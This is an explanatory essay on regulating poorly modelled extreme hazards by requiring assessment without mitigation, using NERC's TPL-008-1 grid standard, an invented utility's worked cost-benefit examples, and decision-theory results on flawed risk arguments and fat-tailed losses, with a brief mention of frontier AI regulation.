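# Requiring Risk Assessment Without Requiring Mitigation: Regulating Extreme Hazards That Models Capture Poorly

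## What is a low-confidence extreme hazard, and what can a regulator require about it?

Some safety rules require an organisation to study an extreme event and consider measures against it, but do not require it to adopt any. They usually accompany stricter rules, which require the same organisation to fix any problems it finds when it studies a better-understood event. Together they form a two-tier obligation, with the first set of rules as its assessment-only tier and the stricter set as its mandated-action tier. The main examples come from US power-grid and nuclear regulation.

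The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's bulk power grid. Its *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events* (TPL-008-1) applies to transmission planners, the offices that check whether a region's high-voltage lines will cope with future demand. The standard requires a planner to simulate a severe heatwave and a severe cold spell, and to test the loss of particular equipment during each. Suppose the planner simulates losing two circuits that share the same towers during the heatwave, and the result is a cascading blackout, in which overloaded lines trip and shift their load to neighbouring lines, which trip in turn. The planner must then "evaluate and document possible actions" that would make the event less likely or less damaging. Once it has done so, it has complied, and it may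 lawfully build nothing without explaining why. If the loss of a single circuit in the same heatwave had broken the performance requirements, the planner would have had to produce a corrective action plan, a binding plan to bring the system up to those requirements.

No planner has to perform either duty under this standard yet. The standard took effect on 1 April 2026, according to the *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's rules. NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2024) allows another 48 months for the first assessment, so it is due by April 2030. The US energy regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), approved the standard in February 2025. In its order, FERC (2025) counted 62 planning coordinators and 204 transmission planners that will have to comply.

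NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for TPL-008-1* (2024) explains why the standard lets the planner stop there. Two circuits fail together less often than one fails alone, and the extreme weather is already improbable, so the engineers who drafted the standard decided that corrective action plans "should not be required" for the double failure. They describe the result as a compromise. Their argument rests on low probability and does not depend on the quality of the models. It is easy to mistake for an argument from poor knowledge because rare events are often poorly understood too.

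### Low probability and low confidence

A hazard's probability is how likely it is to occur, and confidence is how well the evidence supports that probability. Winning a lottery jackpot, for example, is very improbable, but the odds are known with high confidence.

Suppose an engineer uses the records of thousands of similar pumps to estimate that a pump has a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year. Her colleague estimates the same yearly chance of a flood overtopping a dam. He has two rival models of the flood, which give chances of 1 in 50 and 1 in 10,000, and no data to choose between them, so he has taken the average. If both engineers had to make one final decision today, and cared only about expected losses, they would treat the two estimates alike. But further study would affect the estimates differently. More pump records would hardly change the first, while a good test of the flood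 models would either double the second or cut it to a hundredth. Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for the expected gain from learning something before deciding. This value is zero if no result would change the decision.

The flood is a low-confidence hazard, meaning that its likelihood or severity is estimated with a poorly tested model. Such a hazard can still be likely. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on risk assessment in public life, gives the related example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warning. The paper argues that the probabilities needed to manage risk are often imprecise and contested, but that risk managers have to use them anyway because doing nothing is also a choice. It describes the probabilities of disaster that people claim for AI as "very far from tiny".

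### When the argument itself may be wrong

Where a calculated probability is very small, doubt about the calculation can matter more than its result. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the observation that an expert who reports the probability of a catastrophe really reports its probability on the condition that her argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. Then

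$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A).$$

The expert supplies only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if her argument is sound. Suppose she calculates this as one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that her argument is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is. The sound case then contributes 0.99 in a million to the total probability, and the flawed case contributes 10 in a million. The total is about 1.1 in 100,000, or about eleven times her figure, and about 91% of it comes from the possible flaw.

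With the same two assumptions about the flaw, other calculated figures fare very differently:

| Calculated probability | Probability after allowing for a flaw | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 in 100 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.09 in 10,000 | 1.09 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |

Refining the same calculation cannot justify a risk estimate below 1 in 100,000. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example, in which the physicist Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup> for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Such a number is useless as a measure of safety because the chance of an error somewhere in the argument is dozens of orders of magnitude larger.

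A second, independent argument lowers the floor. If it also has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total in the worked example drops back to about 1.1 in a million. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because two teams of modellers often rely on the same background theory.

Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny of the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide the possible failures into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was wrong when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody in his day knew of radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model,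 and got 15 megatons where they had predicted 4 to 8. A calculation error, the mix-up of Imperial and metric units, led to the loss of a NASA Mars probe in 1999. Small error rates also add up over a long argument. One safety analysis for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York State, took around 30 steps to arrive at a risk below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error in the chain would be about 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk.

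The uncertain term in the formula is P(X | ¬A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that for the Large Hadron Collider "we really have very little idea" what it should be. The result depends heavily on it. If the worked example used one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the possibility of a flawed argument would add almost nothing to the estimated risk. The Brookhaven collider had run for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a real gap in its safety argument, but their corrected estimate was still below one in a trillion per year. The formula is therefore better for identifying what we don't know than for producing a number to regulate by.

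The three authors argue that extra uncertainty can hardly lower a calculated probability of one in a billion, since almost any other value is higher. They add that the correction matters little when the calculated probability is moderate, but that holds only if the argument is fairly reliable. Suppose a model gives 1 in 10 and there is an even chance that the model is unsound. The true probability could then lie anywhere from 5% to 55%, depending on how likely the hazard is if the model is unsound, which nobody knows. For a hazard of this sort, low confidence widens the range of possible probabilities but doesn't particularly push the estimate upwards.

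### Where low confidence comes from

The plainest source of low confidence is a shortage of observations. TPL-008-1 asks for at least 40 years of temperature data because NERC's drafters found that shorter records miss too much. In PJM, a large grid region in the eastern United States, preliminary data placed the five worst cold spells of the past 43 years between 1983 and 1994, so a planner with only the most recent 25 years of records would have seen none of them. Even a 40-year record is short. An event with a yearly chance of 1 in 100 has only about a one in three chance of appearing in it, and 40 years without an event are consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a yearly chance as high as 7%. Both calculations assume a stable climate, but FERC writes of the "increasing frequency and intensity" of extreme weather.

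Other models are untested in the conditions that matter. A grid model can match ordinary summer peaks for years and still be wrong about a heatwave more extreme than any in that period. Western Power Pool's *2030 Extreme Weather Study* notes that recent heat and cold have driven up peak loads in ways that earlier planning never tested, and it reports wildfire results both with and without cascading in the model. Ord and colleagues recommend checking a model of rare disasters against the smaller, more common ones it also predicts. This is good advice when the small and large events share a mechanism. It may not work for cascades, because large blackouts come from interactions that stay inactive in small ones.

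The extent of the event may be unknown too. A heatwave has a peak temperature, a duration and an area, and planners can rank past heatwaves differently depending on which they emphasise. The July 2024 draft of NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for TPL-008-1* said that, because so many factors were involved, its drafters were "not in a position" to supply a statistical basis for choosing events. By December they had settled on a three-day average over fixed zones. This convention is sensible and makes the study possible, but it does not predict how large the next heatwave will be.

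Finally, people may disagree on what counts as passing. FERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Weather* opens with US law's definition of reliable operation, under which cascading failures "will not occur" after a sudden disturbance. TPL-008-1 leaves each planner to define its own criteria for recognising a cascade in a simulation, so two planners with identical grids and simulations could reach opposite conclusions about whether their grids pass.

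### From disclosure to a performance level

A regulator who faces such a hazard has more options than ordering a fix or staying silent. In order of strictness:

| Duty | What the organisation must do | What counts as a breach | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Hand over what it already knows | Withholding it | Below both tiers |
| Assess | Study the event | A missing or incomplete study | Assessment-only |
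| Consider measures | Evaluate and document possible actions | No record of the options | Assessment-only |
| Give reasons | Explain why it declined a measure | Missing or inadequate reasons | Assessment-only |
| Carry out self-chosen measures | Do what its own plan promises | Departing from the plan | Between the tiers |
| Meet a set performance level | Achieve a result that the regulator has fixed | Falling short of it | Mandated-action |

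The planner with the cascading blackout has a duty to consider measures. It must also run the simulations and share the results within 60 days with any other grid body that asks in writing and has a reliability need for them. It does not have to give reasons for its decisions. A rule that adds this requirement produces a reasoned review, a written account of why the organisation adopted or declined each measure, which someone else can examine. An inspector can then dispute the organisation's reasons rather than only check that it listed options.

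Self-chosen measures are an awkward case because the organisation must act but also decides how much action is enough. It can therefore comply by faithfully carrying out a weak plan. The table ranks duties by what the law compels, but a duty near the top can still change conduct if the right people read the information it reveals.

A set performance level needs an event to test against. In grid regulation this is the benchmark event, which is defined in advance. Under TPL-008-1 it must be among the 20 most extreme hot or cold conditions in the data, ranked by three-day average temperature across the zone. If those 20 are separate spells in 40 years of data, conditions at least as severe as the twentieth could occur about once every two years, so an "extreme" event may be fairly common. The duty also depends on what fails during the event. The same benchmark heatwave leads to a binding plan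 if losing one circuit breaches the performance requirements, and to a written evaluation if losing two circuits starts a cascade. Nuclear regulators use the related term design basis for the set of events that a plant must by law be able to withstand. The regulator must decide separately what to require for an earthquake larger than the one in the design basis.

The strictest duty is hard to write for a low-confidence hazard because it requires a defined event, a trusted model and a pass mark, which are often lacking. The regulator can set these by convention, as NERC did with its three-day average, and accept that the convention may be wrong. Or it can impose a weaker duty and hope to learn enough from the studies to write a stricter one later.

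Lawmakers now face this choice over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, where the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) urges them to set up reporting by developers that generates evidence. That alone would require disclosure and perhaps assessment, but would leave open whether a developer who finds a serious risk must act on it.

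## How is a two-tier obligation written?

TPL-008-1 contains eleven numbered requirements. R1 to R8 govern how planners build and run their simulations. R9, the mandated-action tier, and R10, the assessment-only tier, set out what planners must do if the grid fails in those simulations. R11 gives other grid bodies access to the results. Much of the standard's practical effect comes from definitions in the earlier requirements, which determine which failures fall under each tier.

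### From a weather record to a simulation

Planning coordinators oversee the plans for a wide area, and transmission planners work on individual networks within it. R1 requires them to agree who does which part of the work. This duty already binds them, because NERC's *Consideration of FERC Order 896 Directives* (2024) schedules it for 12 months after FERC's approval. R1 also requires them to complete the whole assessment at least once every five calendar years, whereas ordinary grid planning runs on a yearly cycle. In its July 2024 draft rationale, NERC justifies the five-year interval by citing the amount of data that planners must collect and coordinate across a wide area.

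NERC divides the North American grid into 20 zones, and R2 requires all the coordinators in a zone to agree on one heatwave and one cold spell. They can pick events from NERC's library or develop their own, but each event must rank among the 20 most extreme in a 40-year record that ends no more than five years before they choose. FERC wanted neighbours to assume the same weather, because a utility that runs short of power in a heatwave may be counting on imports from a region that is just as hot.

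The ranking allows a zone to test its grid against the worst heatwave on record or the twentieth worst. According to NERC's *Summary Response to TPL-008-1 Draft 1 Comments Received* (2024), some companies worried that using severe events from the library would expose problems that were expensive to fix. NERC answered that they could develop their own events.

Under R3 and R4, planners use the chosen temperatures to build a benchmark planning case. This is a computer model of the grid as they expect it to be at least six years ahead, with demand, power-station output, line capacity and imports adjusted for those temperatures. They then build a sensitivity case, which changes at least one assumption about generation, demand or transfers between regions, to test whether the result depends on it. They need both cases for heat and both for cold, so they build at least four.

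FERC had also asked NERC to consider whether planners could use probabilities in these studies. The drafters decided the methods were not ready. NERC explains that every past heatwave and cold spell had knocked out a different set of power stations and lines, and that there was too little data to identify a pattern. A benchmark case is therefore a single set of assumptions with no stated likelihood, and the standard requires no check on those assumptions other than the sensitivity case.

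Planners run each case under three conditions:

- **P0:** no equipment fails. This is still the heatwave, and any power stations that the heat is expected to disable are already missing from the model.
- **P1:** one thing fails, such as a generator, a circuit or a transformer.
- **P7:** two neighbouring circuits fail together because they share the same towers for more than a mile, or a two-pole direct-current line fails completely.

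For P1 and P7, planners simulate only the losses they expect to do the most damage, and R7 requires them to keep their reasons on file. R8 requires two kinds of simulation. A steady-state analysis shows whether any equipment is overloaded or any voltage is out of range at a given moment. A transient stability analysis follows the grid through a disturbance to show whether it settles.

### One utility, two duties

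The grid passes if no equipment exceeds its rating, voltages stay within limits, and there is no cascade, instability or uncontrolled separation (the grid breaking into islands). R9 applies when a benchmark case fails any of these criteria with no equipment lost (P0) or one piece of equipment lost (P1). R10 covers the double failure (P7) in a benchmark case and P0, P1 and P7 in a sensitivity case. It applies only if the simulation shows a cascade, instability or uncontrolled separation, so an overload that leads to none of these does not trigger it.

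Suppose that Eastmere Power, an invented utility, plans for a heatwave in which it expects demand of 10,000 megawatts. Its sensitivity case raises this by 5%. The simulations give these results:

| Case | Equipment lost | Result | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | None | Everything within limits | None |
| Benchmark | One transformer | A line carries 108% of its rating | Corrective action plan (R9) |
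| Benchmark | Two circuits on the northern towers | Cascading blackout | Evaluate and document possible actions (R10) |
| Benchmark | Two circuits on the southern towers | A line carries 115% of its rating | None |
| Sensitivity | None | Voltage becomes unstable and the region blacks out | Evaluate and document possible actions (R10) |
| Sensitivity | One transformer | A line carries 114% of its rating | None |

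Under the mandated-action tier, Eastmere must produce a plan that achieves the required result for the line at 108%, but it can choose the remedy. US law does not let FERC or NERC order anyone to build power stations or transmission lines. FERC lists cheaper options, including energy-efficiency programmes, switching lines and moving maintenance to another season. Eastmere may also plan to cut off some customers if the transformer fails, as long as it documents the alternatives it considered. It must show the plan to retail electricity regulators and ask for their views.

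For the blackout that starts on the northern towers, Eastmere's engineers list three options: moving one circuit to separate towers, installing a system that automatically sheds demand if both circuits trip, and running more local power stations on hot days. They estimate the costs, and the company adopts none of them. It has complied with R10 and doesn't have to show the list to the retail regulator.

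The blackout in the sensitivity case is more troubling because no equipment has failed and demand is only 5% higher than forecast, a plausible error for a heatwave years in the future. Eastmere's good result in the benchmark case therefore depends on an assumption it can't be sure of, yet R10 requires only a written evaluation. If the zone's planners had put 10,500 megawatts in the benchmark case, the same blackout would have required a corrective action plan. The people who choose the assumptions for each case therefore partly decide which tier applies. No utility can do this alone, since the coordinators in a zone must agree on the process, but a whole zone could agree on a benchmark that is easy to meet.

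FERC had seen part of this problem and told NERC to write specific criteria for which outages belong in the benchmark case. The finished standard requires "seasonal and temperature dependent adjustments". NERC says that outages caused by the weather should show up in the data that planners collect, so whether the benchmark case includes them depends largely on the people who supply that data.

The penalties also differ between the tiers. NERC gives every requirement a violation risk factor, which grades how much a breach could endanger the grid. The factor is "High" for R9 and "Lower" for R10, and it is also "Lower" for finishing the whole assessment late. A separate scale, the violation severity level, grades how far the planner fell short. A planner who ignores R10 therefore commits a "Severe" breach of a "Lower" risk requirement. Skipping only the sensitivity cases is a "High" severity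 breach, and skipping only the double failures is a "Severe" one.

### The older rule for extreme events

R10 closely follows the wording of an older requirement in TPL-001, NERC's general planning standard, which already had an assessment-only tier for what it calls extreme events. As FERC describes that tier, planners must study events such as wildfires, hurricanes and tornadoes, along with anything else in their operating experience that might disturb a wide area. If the simulation shows cascading, they must evaluate possible actions but don't have to produce a corrective action plan.

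The two standards differ in how the event is chosen. Some of the extreme events in TPL-001 are only examples, and planners use their own judgement about which could happen in their area. The standard never specifically required them to study extreme heat or cold. The New York grid operator and a Texas utility told FERC that planners already covered heat and cold through the ordinary sensitivity studies under TPL-001. FERC disagreed. Those studies vary individual inputs such as demand, whereas an extreme heatwave can disable many power stations and lines at once.

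In Order No. 896, issued in June 2023, FERC counted seven major heat and cold events since 2011. Operators had to cut off some customers in all seven, and in some events only their quick action prevented an uncontrolled collapse. FERC objected to the lack of heat and cold studies. It also objected to the assessment-only design, because a planner could discover that an event would cause cascading outages and have no obligation to plan a fix. It concluded that planners should "proactively address known system vulnerabilities" through corrective action plans.

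FERC criticised planners' freedom to stop at assessment, but its final order gave NERC enough discretion to preserve that freedom. In 2022 FERC had proposed to require a corrective action plan whenever the grid failed a heat or cold study. The utility APS objected that such plans should focus on "the most likely and impactful events" and should not follow from sensitivity analysis. State utility regulators wanted a cost-benefit test, which FERC refused because the statute doesn't require one. The final order called for corrective action plans only in "specified instances" and let NERC specify them. It expressly left open whether a failure in a sensitivity case should require a plan.

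### Why the drafters drew the line there

The drafters relied on the low probability of double failures, but they also expected R10 to be useful without forcing planners to act. In the July 2024 draft, NERC says that R10's biggest benefit is showing a planner where the major problems are. If one project would solve enough of them, the planner may decide to build it even though the standard doesn't require it. This hope is reasonable, but it depends on planners comparing their possible actions across different failures, which R10 doesn't require.

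According to the same document, early drafts included a further type of failure, P5, in which a fault lasts longer than it should because a piece of protective equipment has no backup. The drafters removed it partly because the analysis was laborious and partly because planners would only have to evaluate possible measures, so any problems they found were "unlikely to result in significant transmission System investment". The second reason could justify removing everything else from R10 as well, because an assessment-only tier has no purpose if a study isn't worth doing unless someone has to act on it. The drafters also had a better reason. Engineers already know the remedy for P5 (install the missing backup), so they would learn little from another study.

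The drafters shortened the list again after the second draft. NERC's *Summary Response to TPL-008-1 Draft 2 Comments Received* (2024) summarises 74 sets of comments from about 118 companies. Some commenters asked NERC to delete R10, saying that it required a lot of work and didn't improve reliability. New England's grid operator wanted the standard to cover only P0 and P1. The drafters kept R10 because they thought it important to study at least some multiple failures, but they cut the list to P7 alone, dropping P2 and P4, two other types in which a single event takes out several pieces of equipment.

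Another commenter asked what planners would do with their "possible actions" and suggested passing them to the operators who run the grid day to day. NERC pointed to R11, which lets other grid bodies request the results. That addresses communication, provided the operators know to ask, but it leaves open who decides whether and when to carry out any of the actions.

The comments also exposed an inconsistency in what triggers the duties. One commenter objected that R9 went too far by covering overloads, when FERC was worried about cascades. The drafters replied that overloads contribute to cascades. That is a good reason to count overloads in both requirements, but R10 leaves them out.

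The drafters offered much less explanation for the sensitivity cases. In both rounds of comments, companies asked whether a failure in a sensitivity case would require a corrective action plan, and NERC simply revised R9 to make clear that it would not. A sensitivity case may be about as likely as the benchmark, so low probability does not obviously justify the difference. A stronger argument would be that planners shouldn't have to spend money on every combination of assumptions that someone can put into a model. But that argument depends on how confident planners are in the assumptions, and it would be more convincing if the standard required them to find out which assumption was right.

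Nobody filed a comment or protest when the finished standard reached FERC. FERC (2025) approved it in a short letter order, which notes that the standard requires corrective action plans in "certain instances" but doesn't discuss R10, so FERC took no position there on whether low probability justifies stopping at assessment. FERC urged planners to comply early if they could. It estimated that review and record-keeping would take 16,880 hours a year and cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $4,500 per planning body, excluding the cost of any fixes. The first assessments aren't due until April 2030, so there is no record yet of how planners use the freedom R10 gives them.

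### The choices any drafter faces

Either the planner or the standard has to define the event. TPL-001 leaves much of this to the planner, who knows the local grid but may avoid the events that are most awkward to study. TPL-008-1 uses a shared event and a fixed list of failures, which makes planners easier to compare and audit but leaves out some hazards. FERC received requests to include hurricanes, wildfires, ice storms and periods of unusually weak wind, but declined, arguing that most such events are more local than a heatwave and tend to reduce electricity demand rather than raise it. A drafter can instead define two events of different severity and later require corrective action plans for both, as NERC did when it extended those plans to the supplemental event in its geomagnetic storm standard.

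The drafter must also decide what triggers the duty to consider measures. R10's trigger is a simulated cascade, instability or separation, and planners partly control it because they set the criteria for recognising one. A more serious problem is that a poorly tested model may wrongly show that the grid will survive, in which case the planner never has to consider any measures. For a low-confidence hazard, it may be better to require a list of possible measures whatever the simulation shows, although this would cost more and some of the work would be wasted on events that the grid can withstand.

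The results of the two tiers go to different readers. Retail regulators see a corrective action plan and can comment on it, while an R10 evaluation is available only to grid bodies that request it and have a reliability need. The standard doesn't require planners to publish either document. There is a good reason for secrecy, since a list of the failures that would black out a region would help an attacker. But a regulator could read the evaluations in confidence. Its power to act on weak reasons would depend on the law behind the standard.

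A five-year cycle gives planners time to coordinate a large study, but a mistake in one assessment, or a weakness that develops just after it, may go unnoticed until the next. R10 also doesn't require a planner to report what became of the possible actions in its previous assessment, and the planner has to keep its evidence only for five years or one full cycle, whichever is longer. A rule meant to build up knowledge about a poorly understood hazard would need to require follow-up reports and longer retention of evidence.

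Finally, the drafter has to define a breach. NERC grades violations of R10 by whether an evaluation is missing, and has no grade for a poor one. An auditor can easily check that a document exists, but a few careless sentences might pass as readily as a thorough engineering study. To enforce quality, the standard would have to specify what an evaluation must contain, such as the cost of each measure, its expected effect and the reason for declining it. During the Order No. 896 proceedings, a committee representing the New England states similarly asked that corrective action plans include "a detailed explanation of how the entity weighed the various options". The drafters adopted a narrow version in R9, which requires a planner who intends to cut off customers after a single failure to document the alternatives. R10 has no equivalent, although it allows planners to reject every option.

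## When is it reasonable to stop at assessment?

NERC's drafters let planners stop at assessment because two circuits rarely fail together in extreme weather. A hazard that models capture poorly needs a different justification, since it may be quite likely. The usual justification is that an organisation that acts too early could spend a lot of money on the wrong problem.

In the earlier example of the dam with two rival flood models, the owner who raises the dam will have spent the money for almost no benefit if the more reassuring model is right. The work could even make things worse, because a higher dam can hold back more water and will do more damage if it fails for some other reason. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects to strong duties of precaution on these grounds, arguing that every step, including inaction, creates some risk, so a rule against creating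 risks forbids everything. A fix can also lock in a poor model. Once a regulator has written a flood height into a standard and owners have built to it, few people have a reason to ask whether the height was right. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, observe that researchers and their funders have little incentive to test the assumptions behind a decision that everyone regards as permanent.

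Studying the flood first costs much less than building, and the owner can still build later. Harris, in *Environmental Policy Making*, describes environmental policy as an extreme case of dynamic decision-making, in which acting later is always one of the options. Until 2023, Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to regulatory analysis, told agencies that they might consider deferring a decision if they lacked data, but warned that delay has costs too (quoted in Sunstein 2024, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*).

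The case against stopping at assessment rests mainly on these drawbacks of delay. The flood may come while the owner is still studying the risk, and no later decision can undo the damage. The owner may also bear little of the loss, since the people downstream lose their homes. And an owner who doesn't want to build has a reason to keep the question open, perhaps by choosing a method that is unlikely to detect the danger or by asking for one more study. Sunstein points out that the lack of information that makes delay attractive also makes it hard or impossible for agencies to weigh its drawbacks against its benefits.

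### A worked example

Suppose that Eastmere Power, the invented utility, faces an ice storm that would do $10 billion of damage across its region. For $200 million, it could install equipment that would cut the damage to $2 billion. Eastmere will retire this part of its network in 20 years. The chance that the storm will strike before then is 10% under its engineers' severe model and 0.1% under their mild model. The engineers think there is a 10% chance that the severe model is right, and studying which model is right would cost $5 million. These figures are invented, and the calculation counts only expected dollars, without discounting.

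| | Severe model is right | Mild model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the storm | 10% | 0.1% |
| Expected loss that the equipment averts | $800m | $8m |
| Net benefit after paying $200m | +$600m | −$192m |

Averaged over the two models, the chance of the storm is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or 1.09%. The equipment would avert $8 billion of damage if the storm came, so its expected benefit is $87 million, and it costs $200 million. If a regulator ordered Eastmere to install it now, society would lose about $113 million on average.

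Now suppose that the study is perfect and Eastmere acts on the result. Nine times out of ten, the study confirms the mild model and Eastmere buys nothing. One time in ten, it confirms the severe model, and the equipment brings a net benefit of $600 million. The expected gain is $60 million, which leaves $55 million after paying for the study. This is the value of information at work. In general, for a study with possible results *r* and a choice of actions *a*,

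$$\text{value} = \sum_r P(r)\,\max_a E[\text{benefit of } a \mid r] \;-\; \max_a E[\text{benefit of } a].$$

The first term is what the decision-maker can expect by choosing the best action after each result, and the second is what she can expect by choosing now. The two are equal if the same action is best after every result.

The study is therefore worth $55 million only if Eastmere is willing to act on it. Suppose the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, with its customers and their neighbours bearing the rest. Then, even if the severe model is right, the equipment would save Eastmere an expected $80 million but cost it $200 million, so the company will decline to buy it if the law allows. The study would then change nothing, and its net value to everyone combined would be minus $5 million.

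Eastmere would buy the equipment after a severe result only if it bore at least 25% of the damage. If it bore more than about 31%, it would pay for the study without any legal duty, because its own expected savings would cover the cost. For a well-informed company that cares only about its own money, a duty only to study the hazard would therefore change the outcome only if the company's share of the damage were between 25% and about 31%. Real companies may never have thought about the hazard, so the duty could help in more cases, but we would need field evidence to know how often they act. Because the range is so narrow, there is good reason to send the study to someone other than the company, such as a regulator that could order the fix, an insurer that could raise the company's premiums, or a court that could make it bear more of the loss.

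No real study of a poorly modelled hazard would be perfect. Suppose the study raises an alarm 80% of the time if the severe model is right and 20% of the time if the mild model is right. The chance of a true alarm is then 8% and the chance of a false one is 18%, so after an alarm there is only a 31% chance (8 in 26) that the severe model is right. Buying the equipment after an alarm is still worthwhile. True alarms bring an expected $48 million, false alarms cost about $35 million and the study costs $5 million, which leaves a net value of about $8 million. The errors remove most of the study's value. They also make voluntary action much less likely, since Eastmere would now buy after an alarm only if it had to bear at least about 80% of the damage.

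### When to order the fix

The regulator can work out how strongly it must believe in the severe model before an immediate mandate pays. If the probability that this model is right is *p*, the equipment averts an expected 800*p* + 8(1 − *p*) million dollars. This equals the $200 million cost when

$$p = \frac{200 - 8}{800 - 8} \approx 24\%.$$

The result is a rule that moves an event from the assessment-only tier to the mandated-action tier when the probability exceeds 24%. At 10%, the ice storm stays in the assessment-only tier. If the imperfect study raises an alarm, the probability rises to 31% and the regulator should order the equipment. If there is no alarm, it falls to about 3% and the storm stays in the assessment-only tier. Nobody will have a precise probability, but the regulator only needs to know whether the evidence puts it above or below 24%. TPL-008-1 has no such rule, even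 for a cascade that a planner finds repeatedly.

The 24% threshold comes from comparing a mandate with doing nothing. If the regulator can get a study quickly and will act on the result, studying first may be better even above the threshold. The next table shows the expected net benefit of each option, in millions of dollars, if the study takes no time. In the last column, Eastmere bears a tenth of the damage and may decline to mitigate.

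| Belief in the severe model | Mandate now | Perfect study, then act | Imperfect study, then act | Study, and Eastmere declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −113 | 55 | 8 | −5 |
| 25% | 6 | 145 | 86 | −5 |
| 40% | 125 | 235 | 164 | −5 |
| 60% | 283 | 355 | 278 | −5 |

At 60%, the imperfect study wastes $5 million. Even without an alarm, the probability that the severe model is right would still be 27%, so the regulator would order the equipment whatever the result. A regulator who believes that strongly in the severe model should either find a better study or do without one. The last column matters more for designing a two-tier obligation. If Eastmere is going to decline anyway, the high value of a study that somebody acts on doesn't justify the assessment-only tier.

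Delay considerably reduces the value of a study. If the storm is equally likely to strike in any of the 20 years, each year without the equipment costs an expected $40 million if the severe model is right. At a 10% belief in that model, each year of study therefore costs about $4 million. A perfect study that took five years would still be worth $35 million, but the imperfect study stops being worthwhile if it takes more than about two and a half years. At a 40% belief, an immediate mandate is better than the perfect study if the study would take more than about seven years, and better than the imperfect study if it would take more than about three.

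TPL-008-1's five-year cycle looks slow by this calculation, at least for a hazard with a similar balance of costs. If the danger is growing quickly, delay would matter less in the early years and more in the later ones. If the mitigation measure takes years to build, the regulator has to count that time too.

Eastmere, however, gains from the delay. At an interest rate of 5%, postponing a $200 million purchase for a year saves it about $10 million, enough to pay for two more studies. The extra year of exposure costs it at most $4 million, even if the severe model is right, because other people bear nine-tenths of the damage. A company in this position has a financial incentive to prolong the uncertainty and can use the savings to fund studies that do so.

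A company's request for another study may be good advice. If a first, imperfect study has raised an alarm, buying the equipment immediately would bring an expected net benefit of about $52 million. A second study of the same quality, with errors independent of the first, would raise this to about $116 million if it took no time, because it would catch many of the false alarms. It would be worth waiting up to six years for. So a regulator can't identify bad faith from a request for more research alone, but it can ask the company to state in advance which result would make it act and by what date it will have that result.

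The threshold also depends on how well the fix works. If the severe model is right about the danger but wrong about its form, and the equipment averts only 40% of the damage, the threshold rises from 24% to about 49%. If the equipment averts 80% but has a 1% chance of misfiring and causing a $5 billion blackout, the threshold is about 31%. The possibility of wrong targets and added risks is therefore a good reason to demand more evidence before ordering an expensive fix, but it doesn't justify demanding certainty.

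### When the loss has no clear upper limit

A change in the size of the loss has a much larger effect. If the ice storm would do $100 billion of damage instead of $10 billion, the threshold falls to 1.5%. Above $250 billion, the equipment pays for itself even if the mild model is right. Studying the two models could not then change the decision, so a study would have no value and the regulator should order the equipment at once. Stopping at assessment is therefore reasonable only if the regulator has some confidence about how bad the event could be, which is often the least certain estimate.

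Weitzman (2009) proved a theorem about this difficulty in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He starts with a bell curve, in which probability falls very quickly as outcomes become more extreme. Using the curve requires knowing its spread, which in practice people estimate from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the spreads that fit the data produces a different curve, Student's *t*. It looks almost the same in the middle but has "fat tails", meaning that extreme outcomes are much more likely than under the bell curve. More data makes the tails thinner, but they stay fatter than the bell curve's with any finite amount of data.

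Weitzman combines this curve with the usual assumption that people value an extra dollar more when they are poorer. As disasters get larger, their probability falls as a power of their size, while the value of an extra dollar to the survivors rises exponentially. The value eventually rises faster than the probability falls, so the expected value of having a little more to consume in the future grows without limit. This result is his "dismal theorem", and it implies that a cost-benefit analysis that ignores the worst outcomes can be wrong by any amount.

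To get a finite answer, somebody has to set a limit on how bad things can get. Weitzman does this with a number, λ, that represents how much consumption society would trade for a lower probability of ruin. For one of the standard assumptions about risk aversion that he uses, his equations reduce to a simple formula for the share of consumption, *w*, that society would give up to remove a probability *q* of ruin:

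$$w = \frac{q\lambda}{1 + q\lambda}.$$

Weitzman calculates that if *q* is 0.5% and λ is 1,000, society should be willing to give up 83% of its consumption. The share falls to 33% if λ is 100, roughly the figure he takes from studies of how people value their own lives, and to 5% if λ is 10. He concedes that he doesn't know the right λ for a civilisation, and nobody else does either, so the theorem can't determine a budget for precaution.

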